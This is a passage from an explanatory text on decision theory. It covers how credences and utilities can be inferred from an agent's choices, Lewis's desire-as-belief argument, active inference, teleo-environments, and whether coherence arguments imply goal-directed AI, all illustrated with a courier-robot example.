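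The ranking leaves less room for different credences when the agent has more at stake. Suppose the robot gives tiny credences to a disaster with desirability −100 and a triumph with desirability 100. Then *c* must lie between −0.01 and 0.01, and the credence in "open" between about 0.698 and 0.702. If the desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, *c* must be zero and the ranking fixes the credences completely. But Broome observes that nobody has given an intuitive account of what preferences must be like for this to happen.

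### Credences that aren't probabilities

Every alternative so far has used probabilities. In 2000 the philosopher Lyle Zynda pointed out that we can drop them too. We can replace each probability *p* with a degree of belief 9*p* + 1, so that certainty is 10 and impossibility is 1. The robot then believes "open" to degree 7.3 and "closed" to degree 3.7. These numbers break the laws of probability, because they add up to 11, while "open or closed" is certain and so has degree 10.

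They also need a new rule for combining belief with utility. For each state, we multiply the degree of belief by the utility and then subtract the utility:

Bridge: (7.3 × 1 − 1) + (3.7 × 0 − 0) = 6.3

Detour: (7.3 × 0.6 − 0.6) + (3.7 × 0.6 − 0.6) = 5.4

These are 9 times the original expected utilities, so the robot makes the same choices. Zynda's example seems to show that we can't tell from an agent's preferences even whether its beliefs obey the laws of probability.

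Zynda concluded that only the features shared by all such representations are real, so an agent can find one thing more likely than another, but there is no fact about how much more likely. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, object that this leaves out too much. People decide immediately whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but they take longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. The obvious explanation is that the gap in confidence is much bigger in the first case. On Zynda's view, we also can't say that one person is more confident of something than another person is.

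A more recent draft, *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, accepts Zynda's example but not his conclusion. We usually measure length so that a stick's length is the sum of the lengths of its parts. We could instead write 10 to the power of the length and multiply the numbers for the parts. The sticks and the laws of physics would be the same, although we would have to write the laws differently. In the same way, 9*p* + 1 with Zynda's rule describes the same beliefs as *p* with the ordinary rule. Anyone who knows that the numbers are on this scale can subtract 1 and divide by 9 to recover how much more likely the robot thinks "open" is than "closed".

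The doubtful robot isn't a recoded version of the confident one, because a code has to be reversible and here both 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.5. The utilities can't be translated on their own either, because the factor of 3/7 depends on the credences. The draft therefore treats 9*p* + 1 as a change of notation and state-dependent utility as a different psychology, a distinction that seems right to me.

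The draft treats caution in much the same way. A robot might believe "open" to degree 0.84 and then, because it dislikes risk, square that number before using it as a weight. The result is about 0.7, so the robot takes the bridge exactly when the confident robot does. On the usual reading, though, this robot is both more confident and more cautious than the other, and the single weight of 0.7 doesn't separate the two.

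### Assuming the problem away, or collecting more data

The most common remedy is to assume that utility doesn't depend on the state. Savage's theory makes this assumption, as do nearly all the methods economists use to measure beliefs. Savage admitted to Aumann that the problem was serious, but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

Part of the assumption is testable. If the robot preferred early to on-time delivery when the bridge was open, and the reverse when it was closed, no state-independent utility function would fit its choices. But Tsakas stresses that passing this test isn't enough to justify the assumption. The doubtful robot ranks the three outcomes the same way in both states, so a state-independent function fits its choices even though that function isn't the robot's own. The assumption is reasonable when we have another reason to think the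 agent has no stake in the state, as with a stranger's coin toss, and unreasonable for the wife.

Other remedies need data beyond ordinary choices between acts. We could ask the robot to compare a delivery on an open-bridge morning with the same delivery on a closed-bridge morning. Ramsey's method allows for this, since in his formula for credence the outcome *b* includes the truth of *P* and the outcome *c* includes its falsity. But to measure the utilities of such outcomes, we have to offer the robot bets like "a delivery with the bridge open if the number of bricks is even, and with the bridge closed if it is odd", which require it to imagine that the bricks control the bridge. Some economists ask people what they would choose if the states had particular probabilities, but these choices are hypothetical too. Edi Karni proposed a method that gets closer to the true credence as the payments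 grow, so an accurate measurement needs very large payments or hypothetical ones.

Tsakas's 2021 paper asks for less. It uses one extra question to find out whether a reported credence is too high or too low. The experimenter needs an action that makes the state more likely, such as sending a repair crew to the bridge, and offers two coin tosses:

- Risky: heads, the robot gets a battery and the crew goes out; tails, neither happens.
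- Hedged: heads, the robot gets a battery; tails, the crew goes out.

Each option gives a half chance of a battery and a half chance of a crew, and the options differ only in whether the two come together. The confident robot is indifferent, because a battery is worth the same to it however likely the bridge is to be open. The doubtful robot gets more from a battery when the bridge is open, so it wants the battery and the crew together. If the crew would raise its credence from 0.5 to 0.6, and we count only the value of the battery, the risky option is worth ½ × (0.6 + 0.4 × 3/7), or about 0.386, and the hedged option is worth ½ × (0.5 + 0.5 × 3/7), or about 0.357. The doubtful robot therefore picks the risky option, and the experimenter can infer that its reported 0.7 is too high.

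The test doesn't measure the size of the overestimate. It also requires the experimenter to have some influence over the state, which is easy with bridge repairs but impossible with the weather or anything that has already happened.

### The proxy method

Tsakas's later method recovers the credence itself. It adds a second uncertain fact, the proxy, which is connected to the state but doesn't matter to the agent once the state is known.

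Suppose the paralyzed man might enter a trial of a new drug, and his wife knows he would have a 50% chance of getting the drug and a 50% chance of getting a placebo. She cares very much whether he recovers, but whether or not he does, she doesn't care which of the two he got. So the experimenter can safely offer her bets on whether he got the drug, with separate bets for the case where he recovers and the case where he doesn't. In the bets for the case where he recovers, she can win money only in a world where he is well, so the extra value of money in that world multiplies both sides of each comparison and cancels.

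Say her bets show that she would be 80% confident that he had received the drug if he recovered, and 40% confident if he stayed paralyzed. Let *x* be her overall credence that he will recover. Her credences about the drug must average out to the known 50%:

0.8*x* + 0.4(1 − *x*) = 0.5, so *x* = 0.25.

This lets us fill in her credences for all four combinations:

| | Recovers | Stays paralyzed | Total |
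|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The 0.25 includes the effect of the trial. Because she thinks the placebo does nothing, her credence that he would recover without the trial equals her credence given the placebo, which is 0.05 ÷ 0.50 = 0.10. Together with her indifference about the insurance, this shows that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as it is if he doesn't.

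The method requires four conditions. The agent must not care about the proxy once she knows the state. Some result of the proxy must leave her original credence unchanged, as the placebo does. Her credence in the proxy must match a publicly known probability. And the proxy must be related to the state, because if she gave the same answer in both cases, any value of *x* would fit. Ordinary choices can test the last condition if we assume the first, but they can't confirm the other three. Tsakas compares the method to instrumental variables in statistics, where researchers replace a doubtful assumption about the variable they care about with a more plausible one about a variable they have chosen. If no drug trial is available, the experimenter can tell the wife that a doctor predicts recovery but has a 50% chance of being a charlatan.

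The answer can be sensitive to small errors. If the wife had said 45% instead of 40%, *x* would be about 0.14 and her credence without the trial would be about 0.06, a little over half the original figure. A proxy that is only weakly related to the state makes the answer more sensitive, because the two reports are then close together and the calculation divides by the difference between them.

The depot's lamp can serve as a proxy for the bridge. The robot's conditional bets show that its credence in green is 0.9 if the bridge is open and 0.1 if it is closed, and the depot's records show green on 66% of mornings. Solving 0.9*x* + 0.1(1 − *x*) = 0.66 gives *x* = 0.7 as the robot's credence that the bridge is open, which is correct for the confident robot. The doubtful robot, with a credence of 0.5, should expect green only half the time, so if it accepts the records, it has to change its credence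 about the bridge. If it hasn't seen them, the third condition fails and the method wrongly returns 0.7. An ordinary bet on the lamp wouldn't reveal the mistake. To the doubtful robot, a battery received only if the lamp is green is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 3/7, or about 0.471, and a battery for certain is worth about 0.714. The ratio is 0.66, so it bets on green just as a robot that believed the records would.

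### Do the theorems define belief?

All these remedies assume that the robot has a real credence, which the observer can get right or wrong. Some decision theorists deny this, holding that an agent's credences and utilities are just the numbers that a representation theorem derives from its preferences.

Meacham and Weisberg reply that a theorem of this kind only shows how we can represent an agent. We can represent a cash machine as a tireless bank teller, but it isn't one. Even if Sherlock Holmes acquired Moriarty's beliefs and desires, the theorem would assign him the same probabilities and utilities as before, as long as he kept his own preferences.

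The defender needs a further claim to connect the numbers with the mind, and Meacham and Weisberg argue that it will be either unsupported or uninteresting. If it is a claim about actual people, the evidence is against it. Many people violate the axioms in Allais's choices. Many will also drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. Other theories, such as Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, approximate people's choices better, which weakens the reply that the numbers are approximately right. The defender might instead say that the numbers would be right for anyone who satisfied the axioms, but nobody has studied such people, and they might be like the doubtful robot.

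The defender could instead make the claim true by definition. But then people who violate the axioms have no credences, and psychologists who study confidence are studying something else. The advice to maximize expected utility also becomes empty, because everyone it applies to already follows it.

The same gap weakens a popular argument for having probabilistic credences. The argument says that our preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, and that anyone whose preferences satisfy them has probabilistic credences. David Christensen tried to repair it by adding the norm that if you are more confident of *B* than of *A*, you ought to prefer staking a prize on *B*. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this norm constrains only the order of an agent's credences. For example, if we replace each credence *p* below 1 with 1/(1 − *p*) − 2, "open" gets 1.33 and "closed" gets −0.57. These aren't probabilities,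 but a robot with these credences would still obey Christensen's norm by staking its battery on "open".

The force of these objections depends partly on what a preference is. *Qualitative grounds of quantitative probability* distinguishes a behavioral conception, in which preferences are dispositions to choose, from a mentalistic one, in which a preference is an attitude like desire that compares two things. Meacham and Weisberg intend their arguments to work on either conception. But for a mentalist, the doubtful robot can prefer a delivery on an open-bridge morning to one on a closed-bridge morning even if nobody could ever offer it that choice, and this preference distinguishes it from the confident robot. A behaviorist who looks only at choices between acts cannot appeal to this preference and has to say that the two robots believe and want the same things, while a behaviorist who also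 counts the choice between the coin tosses can tell them apart.

Patrick Maher offered a defense that lies between these views. He held that an attribution of credences and utilities is correct if it belongs to the interpretation that makes the best sense of a person's preferences. This works well for the wife if we know that she loves her husband and has read the medical reports, because a credence of 10% then makes better sense of her than one of 90%. But if we knew only her choices about insurance, the simplest interpretation would give money the same value in both cases and get her credence wrong.

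Other theorists have replied that the mistake is harmless. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) reports that they regard state-independent utility as a convenient way to separate tastes from probabilities. The probabilities may differ from the agent's actual beliefs, but they predict its choices between acts equally well. Tsakas answers that people want to know beliefs for purposes other than predicting the agent's choices. For example, an investor who asks a property expert about future house prices wants to use the expert's credence in her own decision, not to predict whether the expert will buy a house.

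Likewise, either description of the doubtful robot at the river will predict which route it takes. But suppose a ferry company wants to know how likely the bridge is to be closed, to decide how many boats to run. If the company infers the robot's credence from the routes and bets the robot chooses, it will plan for a 30% chance of closure, when the robot puts the chance at 50%.

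## Deciding whether beliefs and desires are different kinds of state

The ferry company wanted to know what the robot believes, separately from what it wants. That question makes sense only if beliefs and desires are different things. David Hume thought they were, and wrote that reason is the slave of the passions. Lewis (1999), in *Desire as belief II*, takes him to mean that our actions serve our desires according to our beliefs. On this Humean view, belief alone never moves an agent, so if the robot believes the bridge is open, it will go there only if it wants something on the other side.

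The Humean view seems to have counterexamples. In *Desire as belief* (1999, first published in 1988), Lewis describes your department choosing between two job candidates. Neiss is your friend and a pleasure to work with. Meane is neither, but is slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good, so a belief seems to have moved you against your desires. Lewis replies that you also had a desire to hire the best candidate. It was a "cold" desire, which came with no enthusiasm, but the Humean view allows for such desires.

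A Humean can give this reply in every such case by adding whatever cold desire would explain the action. To avoid relabeling beliefs as desires, the Humean needs an independent way to tell them apart.

### Direction of fit

The usual proposal is that beliefs and desires have different "directions of fit". Beliefs should change to match the world, while desires should change the world to match them. In *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, Sobel and Copp (2001) trace the idea to an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. The list is like a desire because, if the man's purchases don't match it, he has bought the wrong things. The detective's record is like a belief because, if the purchases don't match it, the record is wrong.

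Michael Smith tried to replace the metaphor with a description of how the two states behave. When someone seems to perceive that *p* is false, a belief that *p* tends to disappear, while a desire that *p* tends to persist and to dispose the person to make *p* true. Suppose the robot's memory contains an item that means "the parcel is on the doorstep", but its camera shows an empty doorstep. By this test, the item was a belief if the robot deletes it, and a desire if the robot keeps it and fetches the parcel.

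Sobel and Copp object that perceptions don't always remove contrary beliefs. An experienced driver who sees what looks like a puddle on a hot road still believes the road is dry, because she knows the puddle is an illusion. A perception tends to remove a contrary belief only if the person takes the perception to be accurate, which is itself a belief. So Smith's account is either wrong about the driver or uses belief to explain what a belief is.

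Desires can also fail the test. A fair-weather fan wants her team to win, but stops wanting this when she sees them losing. Sobel and Copp argue that it doesn't help to appeal to what the states ought to do instead of what they do. Saying that a belief is correct only if it is true, while a desire can be proper without being satisfied, takes for granted the difference between being true and being satisfied, which the metaphor was meant to explain.

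The circularity matters less to an engineer who isn't trying to define belief from scratch. If she already knows which part of the robot's memory records what it accepts as seen, she can use Smith's test to sort the rest. But the metaphor doesn't explain why one state couldn't have both directions of fit. For example, the belief that early delivery is good might change with evidence about customers and also cause the robot to go to the bridge.

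### Desire as belief about the good

Lewis tried to show that desires can't be beliefs of this kind. The view he attacked is that a rational agent desires *A* exactly as much as it believes that *A* is good. If we measure desirability on a scale from 0 to 1, and assume that things are simply good or not good, the view becomes

V(*A*) = Cr(*A* is good).

Lewis's argument also requires that learning that *A* is true doesn't change how desirable *A* is. After the agent learns *A*, its credence that *A* is good becomes Cr(*A* is good | *A*), the credence it previously had on the supposition that *A* was true. If the desirability is to stay the same, then

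Cr(*A* is good | *A*) = Cr(*A* is good).

This means that "*A*" and "*A* is good" must be probabilistically independent. They must also stay independent whatever the agent learns, because the view is supposed to hold for rational agents at all times.

Let *A* be "the parcel arrives early", and suppose that the robot has a credence of 0.5 in *A* and 0.5 that *A* is good. If these two propositions are independent, each of the four combinations has a credence of 0.25. Now the robot learns that at least one of the propositions is true. A dispatcher might tell it, for example, that any parcel that doesn't arrive early today should have done so.

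| | Before | After learning "*A* or *A* is good" |
|---|---|---|
| Early, and early is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Early, and early is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not early, and early is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not early, and early is not good | 1/4 | 0 |

The robot's credence that early delivery is good rises to 2/3. But its credence that early delivery is good, given that the parcel arrives early, is (1/3) ÷ (2/3), which is still 1/2. The propositions are no longer independent, so the robot can't satisfy both requirements. Lewis was unwilling to give up Bayesian updating or the requirement that learning *A* leaves its desirability unchanged, so he rejected the view that desires are beliefs.

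Making the equation approximate doesn't help, because the gap between the two sides can be large. Williams (2010) argues in *Counterfactual desire as belief* that switching from Jeffrey's theory to causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by their effects, doesn't avoid the problem either.

### Replies to Lewis

In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) accept Lewis's proof but point out that it assumes the meaning of "*A* is good" stays fixed while the agent's credences change. On some theories of ethics, the meaning isn't fixed. If "good" means "in line with the speaker's standards", the sentence expresses a different proposition when the speaker's standards change. The same may be true of "right". If the right route is the one with the highest expected goodness by the robot's own credences, then "the bridge is the right route" changes its meaning whenever those credences change.

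Lewis had considered this solution and thought it too easy. If we may choose a new proposition for each state of mind, we can nearly always find one whose credence equals the desirability of *A*, but it need not have anything to do with goodness. Hájek and Pettit answer that theories of "good" and "right" can give us better reasons for choosing a proposition than that the numbers match. This saves the equation, but on the simplest of these theories it does little to threaten Hume's view. If "*A* is good" means "I approve of *A*", then the belief that *A* is good is a belief about one's own approval, and the approval is still a separate state.

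Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, keep the meaning fixed and separate facts from values. They describe each possible world by a factual part, such as when the parcel arrives, and an evaluative part, such as whether early delivery is good. If the agent's credence in each world is the product of its credences in the two parts, then learning a fact never changes its credences about values. The equation then holds for factual propositions, and still holds as the agent learns more facts.

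The dispatcher's remark breaks the separation because it is partly about facts and partly about values. Bradley and List think that in such cases we should no longer expect the desirability of *A* to stay the same when the agent learns *A*. The remark gave the robot a reason to think early delivery is good, but that reason applies only to parcels that don't arrive early. If this parcel does arrive early, the reason disappears, so it is sensible for the robot's credence that early delivery is good to fall from 2/3 to 1/2.

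But this also suggests that the equation was wrong to begin with. Jeffrey's averaging rule counts only the worlds where *A* is true, so when the robot considers how good it would be for the parcel to arrive early, it should already set aside evidence that wouldn't count if the parcel did. The right number is then 1/2 even before it learns when the parcel arrives. Huw Price proposed an equation of this kind in 1989:

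V(*A*) = Cr(*A* is good | *A*).

In the example, both sides are 1/2 before and after the dispatcher speaks. According to Campbell's *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (2017), Lewis replied that this amounts to desiring *A* to the extent that one expects something objectively good to happen if *A* is true. Any two rational agents with the same credences would then have the same desires. Lewis called this version comparatively unproblematic and didn't try to refute it. Campbell doubts that it implies shared desires, because what counts as good could differ between agents.

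Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, object to Lewis's other requirement. They argue that if desirability is news value, as in Jeffrey's theory, news the agent already has is worth nothing. Suppose the robot has set off for the bridge with a credence of 0.7 that it is open. If we put the average desirability at zero, "open" has a desirability of 0.3. This falls to zero when the robot learns that the bridge is open, but only because we have moved the zero point. If we leave the scale where it was, early delivery is worth as much to the robot after the news as before, and Lewis's argument still holds.

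Their other objection doesn't depend on the scale. Suppose Ann and Bob have fallen overboard. You are almost certain that it would be good to save each of them, and you think saving both would be about twice as desirable as saving one. If desirability equals credence, your credence that it would be good to save both would have to be almost 2. That is impossible, so goodness must come in degrees.

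Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, allows for this by equating the desirability of something with its expected goodness. He thinks both Humeans and their opponents should accept this. The equation may still be vulnerable to arguments like Lewis's. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proves that it can hold together with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases, so its defenders have to reject at least one of those conditions.

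Suppose that they can. The robot's utility of 0.6 for on-time delivery could then be an estimate of how good on-time delivery is. For example, the robot might give equal credence to on-time delivery being worth 0.2 and being worth 1. It would choose the same route as if 0.6 were a brute preference, but it would respond differently to evidence. If customers reported that on-time parcels arrive after their shops have closed, the estimate would fall, while a brute preference for on-time delivery would not change. A Humean can still ask why the robot acts on its estimates of goodness, since another robot could have the same estimates and ignore them. The Humean would say that only the first robot wants to do good. Lewis's theorem doesn't settle whether this want is a further state or just part of what it is for a rational agent to believe that something is good.

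### Goals as probability distributions

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience that extends Friston's free energy principle to action, uses probabilities to represent goals as well as beliefs. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) compares it with utility maximization. Both kinds of agent have a world-model, beliefs about a hidden state of the world, and a policy. The utility maximizer updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, while the active inference agent chooses, from a limited set of possible beliefs, the ones closest to the Bayesian answer. If the set is unlimited, both agents reach the same beliefs.

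The main difference is that the active predictor represents its goals with a probability distribution *g* instead of a utility function. This goal distribution assigns high probabilities to the observations the agent would like to receive. The surprise of an observation *x* relative to *g* is −log *g*(*x*). For a creature whose goal distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C, being cold is surprising in this sense, so it puts on a coat.

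For one observation, the agent chooses the policy with the lowest value of

E[−log *g*(*x*)] − I(*z*; *x*),

where the first term is the average surprise and I(*z*; *x*) is the amount of information that the agent expects the observation to give about the hidden state *z*. With several observations, we add up the terms.

If we ignore the information term and let

*u*(*x*) = log *g*(*x*),

then minimizing average surprise is the same as maximizing expected utility. We can also go in the other direction, by raising *e* to the power of each utility and dividing by the total so that the results add up to 1. Here is the translation for the robot, with natural logarithms:

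| | Early | On time | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Goal probability | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Surprise | 0.71 | 1.11 | 1.71 |

The bridge has an average surprise of 0.7 × 0.71 + 0.3 × 1.71 = 1.01, and the detour has a surprise of 1.11. The robot takes the bridge because its average surprise is lower by 0.1, which is also the difference in expected utility. The 0.49 is neither a prediction nor a target frequency, since the robot would choose early delivery every morning if it could.

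The translation covers any bounded utility function over observations, with utilities that add up over time. It doesn't cover preferences about anything beyond the observations. For example, a robot whose goal distribution favors successful scans has no reason to avoid scanning the spare tag in the depot.

The information term can change the robot's choice. If its credence that the bridge is open is only 0.5, the bridge has an average surprise of 1.21 and the detour 1.11, so a utility maximizer would take the detour. But driving to the bridge will reveal whether it is open, which provides log 2, or about 0.69, of information. The detour reveals nothing about the bridge. Subtracting the information lowers the bridge's score to 0.52 and leaves the detour's at 1.11, so the active predictor takes the bridge.

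A utility maximizer also values information, but only because it can lead to better choices later. As Levine explains, the active predictor values information directly, as a substitute for planning ahead that takes less computation. This can lead it to seek information it can't use. On the last morning before the depot closes for good, the robot would still drive to the bridge, even though knowing about it would no longer help.

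The term also means that the unit of utility is no longer just a convention. At a credence of 0.5, multiplying all the robot's utilities by 10 raises the detour's advantage in average surprise from 0.1 to 1. This exceeds the 0.69 for information, so the active predictor now takes the detour.

An old objection to theories of this kind is that an agent that minimizes surprise should sit in a dark, quiet room, where nothing unexpected happens. That would follow if the agent measured surprise against its own predictions. Levine notes the two standard answers, which are that a dark room is surprising under the goal distribution of an agent whose goal is to deliver parcels, and that it does poorly on the information term because it offers nothing to learn.

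Beliefs and goals can both be written as probabilities, but goals are still not beliefs, because the two have different directions of fit. In Levine's account, perception changes the belief to fit the world, and action changes the world to fit the goal. When the creature feels cold, for example, it changes its belief about its temperature but keeps its goal distribution and puts on a coat.

### Teleo-environments

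McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, combine an agent's beliefs and desires in a single object. They start from a policy, which they assume the observer knows completely, and ask which problems it would solve optimally. They describe each problem by a "teleo-environment", which receives the agent's actions and returns sensor readings, along with a success signal that the agent can't see. A policy is optimal if it maximises the probability that success occurs at least once.

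If a policy is optimal for some teleo-environment, an observer may describe the agent as believing it is in that environment and pursuing the kind of success it specifies. The environment does not have to resemble the agent's real surroundings. Many teleo-environments can fit the same policy, and every deterministic policy is the only optimal policy for at least one teleo-environment.

McGregor and colleagues use the following case to show how such descriptions change over time. On the first step, the agent either succeeds, with probability 0.9, and enters environment X, or fails and enters environment Y. It can't sense which has happened. It must then take action A to succeed in X, or action B to succeed in Y.

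Suppose a customer needs one copy of a contract and the courier robot has two. It sends one by drone, which has a 0.9 chance of reaching the customer at home. If the drone doesn't arrive, the customer goes to the office to look for another copy. The robot hears nothing back and has to decide where to take its second copy.

| | Drone arrived, customer at home (0.9) | Drone failed, customer at office (0.1) | Chance of at least one delivery |
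|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the home | delivered twice | not delivered | 0.9 |
| Go to the office | delivered once | delivered once | 1 |

The robot should go to the office, although the customer is probably at home. If the customer is at home, the contract has already arrived and nothing the robot does matters. An observer who saw only the second trip might conclude that the robot was sure the customer was at the office.

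If the observer updates the attributed teleo-environment by Bayes' rule using only what the robot has seen, the result gives a probability of 0.9 that the customer is at home and still counts any future delivery as a success. The best policy for that problem is to go to the home, so this description doesn't fit the robot. To get a description that fits, the observer also has to condition on the robot not having succeeded yet, which makes the probability that the customer is at the office 1.

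McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering. They prove that if a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, then after any possible series of actions and sensor readings, the rest of the policy is optimal for the teleo-environment updated in this way. This can fail for agents with limited memory. The update has the form of Bayes' rule, but it conditions on a failure that the agent never observed and probably didn't happen.

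This isn't an objection to ordinary Bayesian updating. A person in the robot's position could keep a credence of 0.9 that the customer is at home and still go to the office, because she would see that her choice matters only if the customer is not at home. McGregor and colleagues show that we can describe the robot in the same way if we change the goal. They replace the original teleo-environment with one in which success can occur only once, so a second delivery doesn't count. Ordinary updating then works, and the best policy is still to go to the office.

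So there are two descriptions of the robot on its second trip. In one, it is certain the customer is at the office and wants to deliver a contract. In the other, it thinks the customer is probably at home, but wants a delivery only if there hasn't been one already. Both fit everything the robot does, before and after the drone leaves. If an engineer found a credence of 0.9 stored in the robot's memory, she would have good reason to prefer the second description, but she couldn't get that reason from the robot's policy.

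## Ruling out descriptions that would fit any behavior

Both accounts of the robot's second trip with the contract fit everything it did, but each would have failed if the robot had driven to the customer's home. Other descriptions can't fail, because they fit any behavior. Any object maximizes a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the object does and 0 to everything else. If the courier robot takes the bridge, it maximizes a function that gives 1 to taking the bridge, and if it takes the detour, it maximizes a different one. A stone also maximizes such a function, whether it falls off a ledge or stays on it. One critic has called this the Texas sharpshooter utility function, after the marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet holes.

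The recipe can fail when the object acts more than once. Suppose the robot takes the bridge every morning and wears out after 10 mornings, but would last for 20 if it spent one of them at the workshop. If it scores 1 for each morning it follows its real policy, that policy scores 10 and a policy with one workshop visit scores 19, so the real policy doesn't maximize the total. We can fix this by giving 0 to every morning after the first departure from the real policy.

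### A goal for every fixed rule

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) uses the same device to prove a general theorem about teleo-environments, which are imagined problems where the best policy maximizes the probability of at least one success. A policy is the only optimal one for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that it never chooses actions at random.

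Suppose the robot takes the bridge after a dry night and the detour after a wet one. Now imagine an environment where it has an even chance of success each morning as long as it has never broken this rule, and no chance at all once it has. If it always keeps the rule, it is certain to succeed eventually. If it first breaks the rule on the third morning, it has had two chances, so its probability of success is only 3/4. Breaking the rule on any morning leaves the probability below 1, so no other policy does as well. (Wet and dry nights must both remain possible, or the robot could change its response to one of them at no cost.)

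A policy that tosses coins can't be the only optimal one. Its chance of success is an average of the chances of the deterministic policies that the coins might select, so if it is optimal, some of those are optimal too. But every policy, including this one, is optimal in an environment where nothing the robot does makes any difference, so each has at least one description as a perfectly rational agent.

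The theorem can fail if we compare a policy only with others that have the same limitations. Suppose the robot has to take the second of two identical turnings and can't remember whether it has already passed one. If it always turns, it takes the first, and if it never turns, it misses both. Tossing a fair coin at each turning succeeds a quarter of the time, and any other fixed chance of turning does worse, so the coin toss is the only optimal policy among those without memory. McGregor and colleagues give an example of this kind, based on a puzzle about an absent-minded driver.

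McGregor and colleagues call their theorem "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for anyone who hopes to recognize agents by checking whether their behavior is optimal for something. The theorem has this consequence because the observer may invent the environment as well as the goal. In the environment with the wet and dry nights, the robot believes that doing anything other than what it does would remove all hope of success. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such an explanation will rarely, if ever, be useful.

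### From coherence to goal-directed behavior

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used trivial utility functions to dispute the argument that advanced AI systems will make coherent choices and therefore pursue goals in dangerous ways. Unlike Thornley, he accepted that an agent with coherent choices has a utility function, but argued that having a utility function need not mean having a goal.

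His examples included a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Both maximize some utility function, but neither seems to be aiming at anything. He also pointed out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are mostly about lotteries. Without uncertainty, they require little more than a transitive ranking, and it would be strange if that alone made a machine dangerous.

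Shah thought people might well build AI systems that have goals, but that this would depend on the builders and would not follow from the theorems.

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but thinks it misses a connection. He argues that if an observer finds it useful to model something as a utility maximizer, it will also seem goal-directed to that observer. This seems right for the twitching robot, since nobody gains anything by modeling it as a utility maximizer. But Fernandez shifts the question from whether a utility function exists to whether one is useful, which the theorems don't address.

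In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) grants that coherence arguments permit any behavior, but argues that they may still discourage some of it. For example, a robot that pays 3 tokens for a series of trades that returns it to the bridge slot where it started is coherent if it values the sequence of trades for its own sake. But if it also needs the tokens to recharge, it has a reason to stop. Such reasons make goal-directed behavior more likely, but not inevitable.

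Other critics argue that if developers reward a system for results, policies that go in circles score badly and training removes them. This is a good reason to expect goal-directed systems, but it depends heavily on the premise that developers reward results. One commentator imagines pupils in a pretend stock market who don't care about money and only want the prices to match their favorite numbers. They will leave easy profits for anyone who wants them. Another replies that these pupils will soon run out of money, and traders who do want it will then dominate the market. Even so, the market selects for coherence about money because traders need money to keep trading.

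### Splitting behavior into a reward and a planner

So far, each description has treated the object as perfectly good at getting what it wants. Real agents make mistakes, and allowing for them gives the observer even more freedom in choosing a description. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function assigns a number from −1 to 1 to each action in each situation. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all the person's skills and biases. A pair fits if its planner turns its reward function into the person's actual policy.

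Every reward function can be paired with a planner so that the two together fit the person's behavior, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the person's actual policy. Watching for longer wouldn't help the observer, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

Suppose the robot takes the bridge when the traffic bulletin puts the chance of an open bridge above 0.6, but a bug also sends it to the bridge every Monday. On a Monday when the chance is 0.4, it picks a route with an expected utility of 0.4 over one with 0.6. At least five pairs fit this behavior:

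| Reward | Planner | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1, on time 0.6, none 0 | picks the best route, except for the Monday bug | it wants deliveries and sometimes errs on Mondays |
| 1 for whatever the robot does, 0 for anything else | picks the highest reward | it never makes a mistake |
| −1 for whatever the robot does, 0 for anything else | picks the lowest reward | it always makes the worst choice |
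| 0 for everything | ignores the reward and follows the robot's rule | it wants nothing |
| Early −1, on time −0.6, none 0 | picks the worst route, except for the Monday bug | it wants parcels not to arrive, and usually fails |

An engineer would choose the first row. Armstrong and Mindermann call the next three degenerate pairs. The last row reverses both the reward and the planner in the first, and doing the same to any pair that fits the behavior gives another pair that fits.

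How we should help the robot depends on which description we choose. If we choose the first row, we should fix the bug. If we choose the second, we should change nothing, because the robot wants to visit the bridge on Mondays. If we choose the last, we should close the bridge.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a result about regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one available. Whatever a helper does, its regret is at least half of the largest possible under some reward function. For example, suppose a helper can open or close the bridge but doesn't know whether the robot values early delivery at 1 or −1, with no delivery at 0. Either choice risks a regret of 1. Tossing a coin to decide gives an expected regret of 0.5, whichever value is correct.

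### Why simplicity doesn't help

The description in which the robot wants nothing is simpler than the engineer's, so we can't single out the engineer's by choosing the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The robot's rule fits on one line: "bridge if it is Monday or the chance exceeds 0.6, otherwise detour". The description in which the robot wants nothing needs only that line and a utility of zero. The engineer's needs three utilities, a method for calculating expected utility and an account of the bug.

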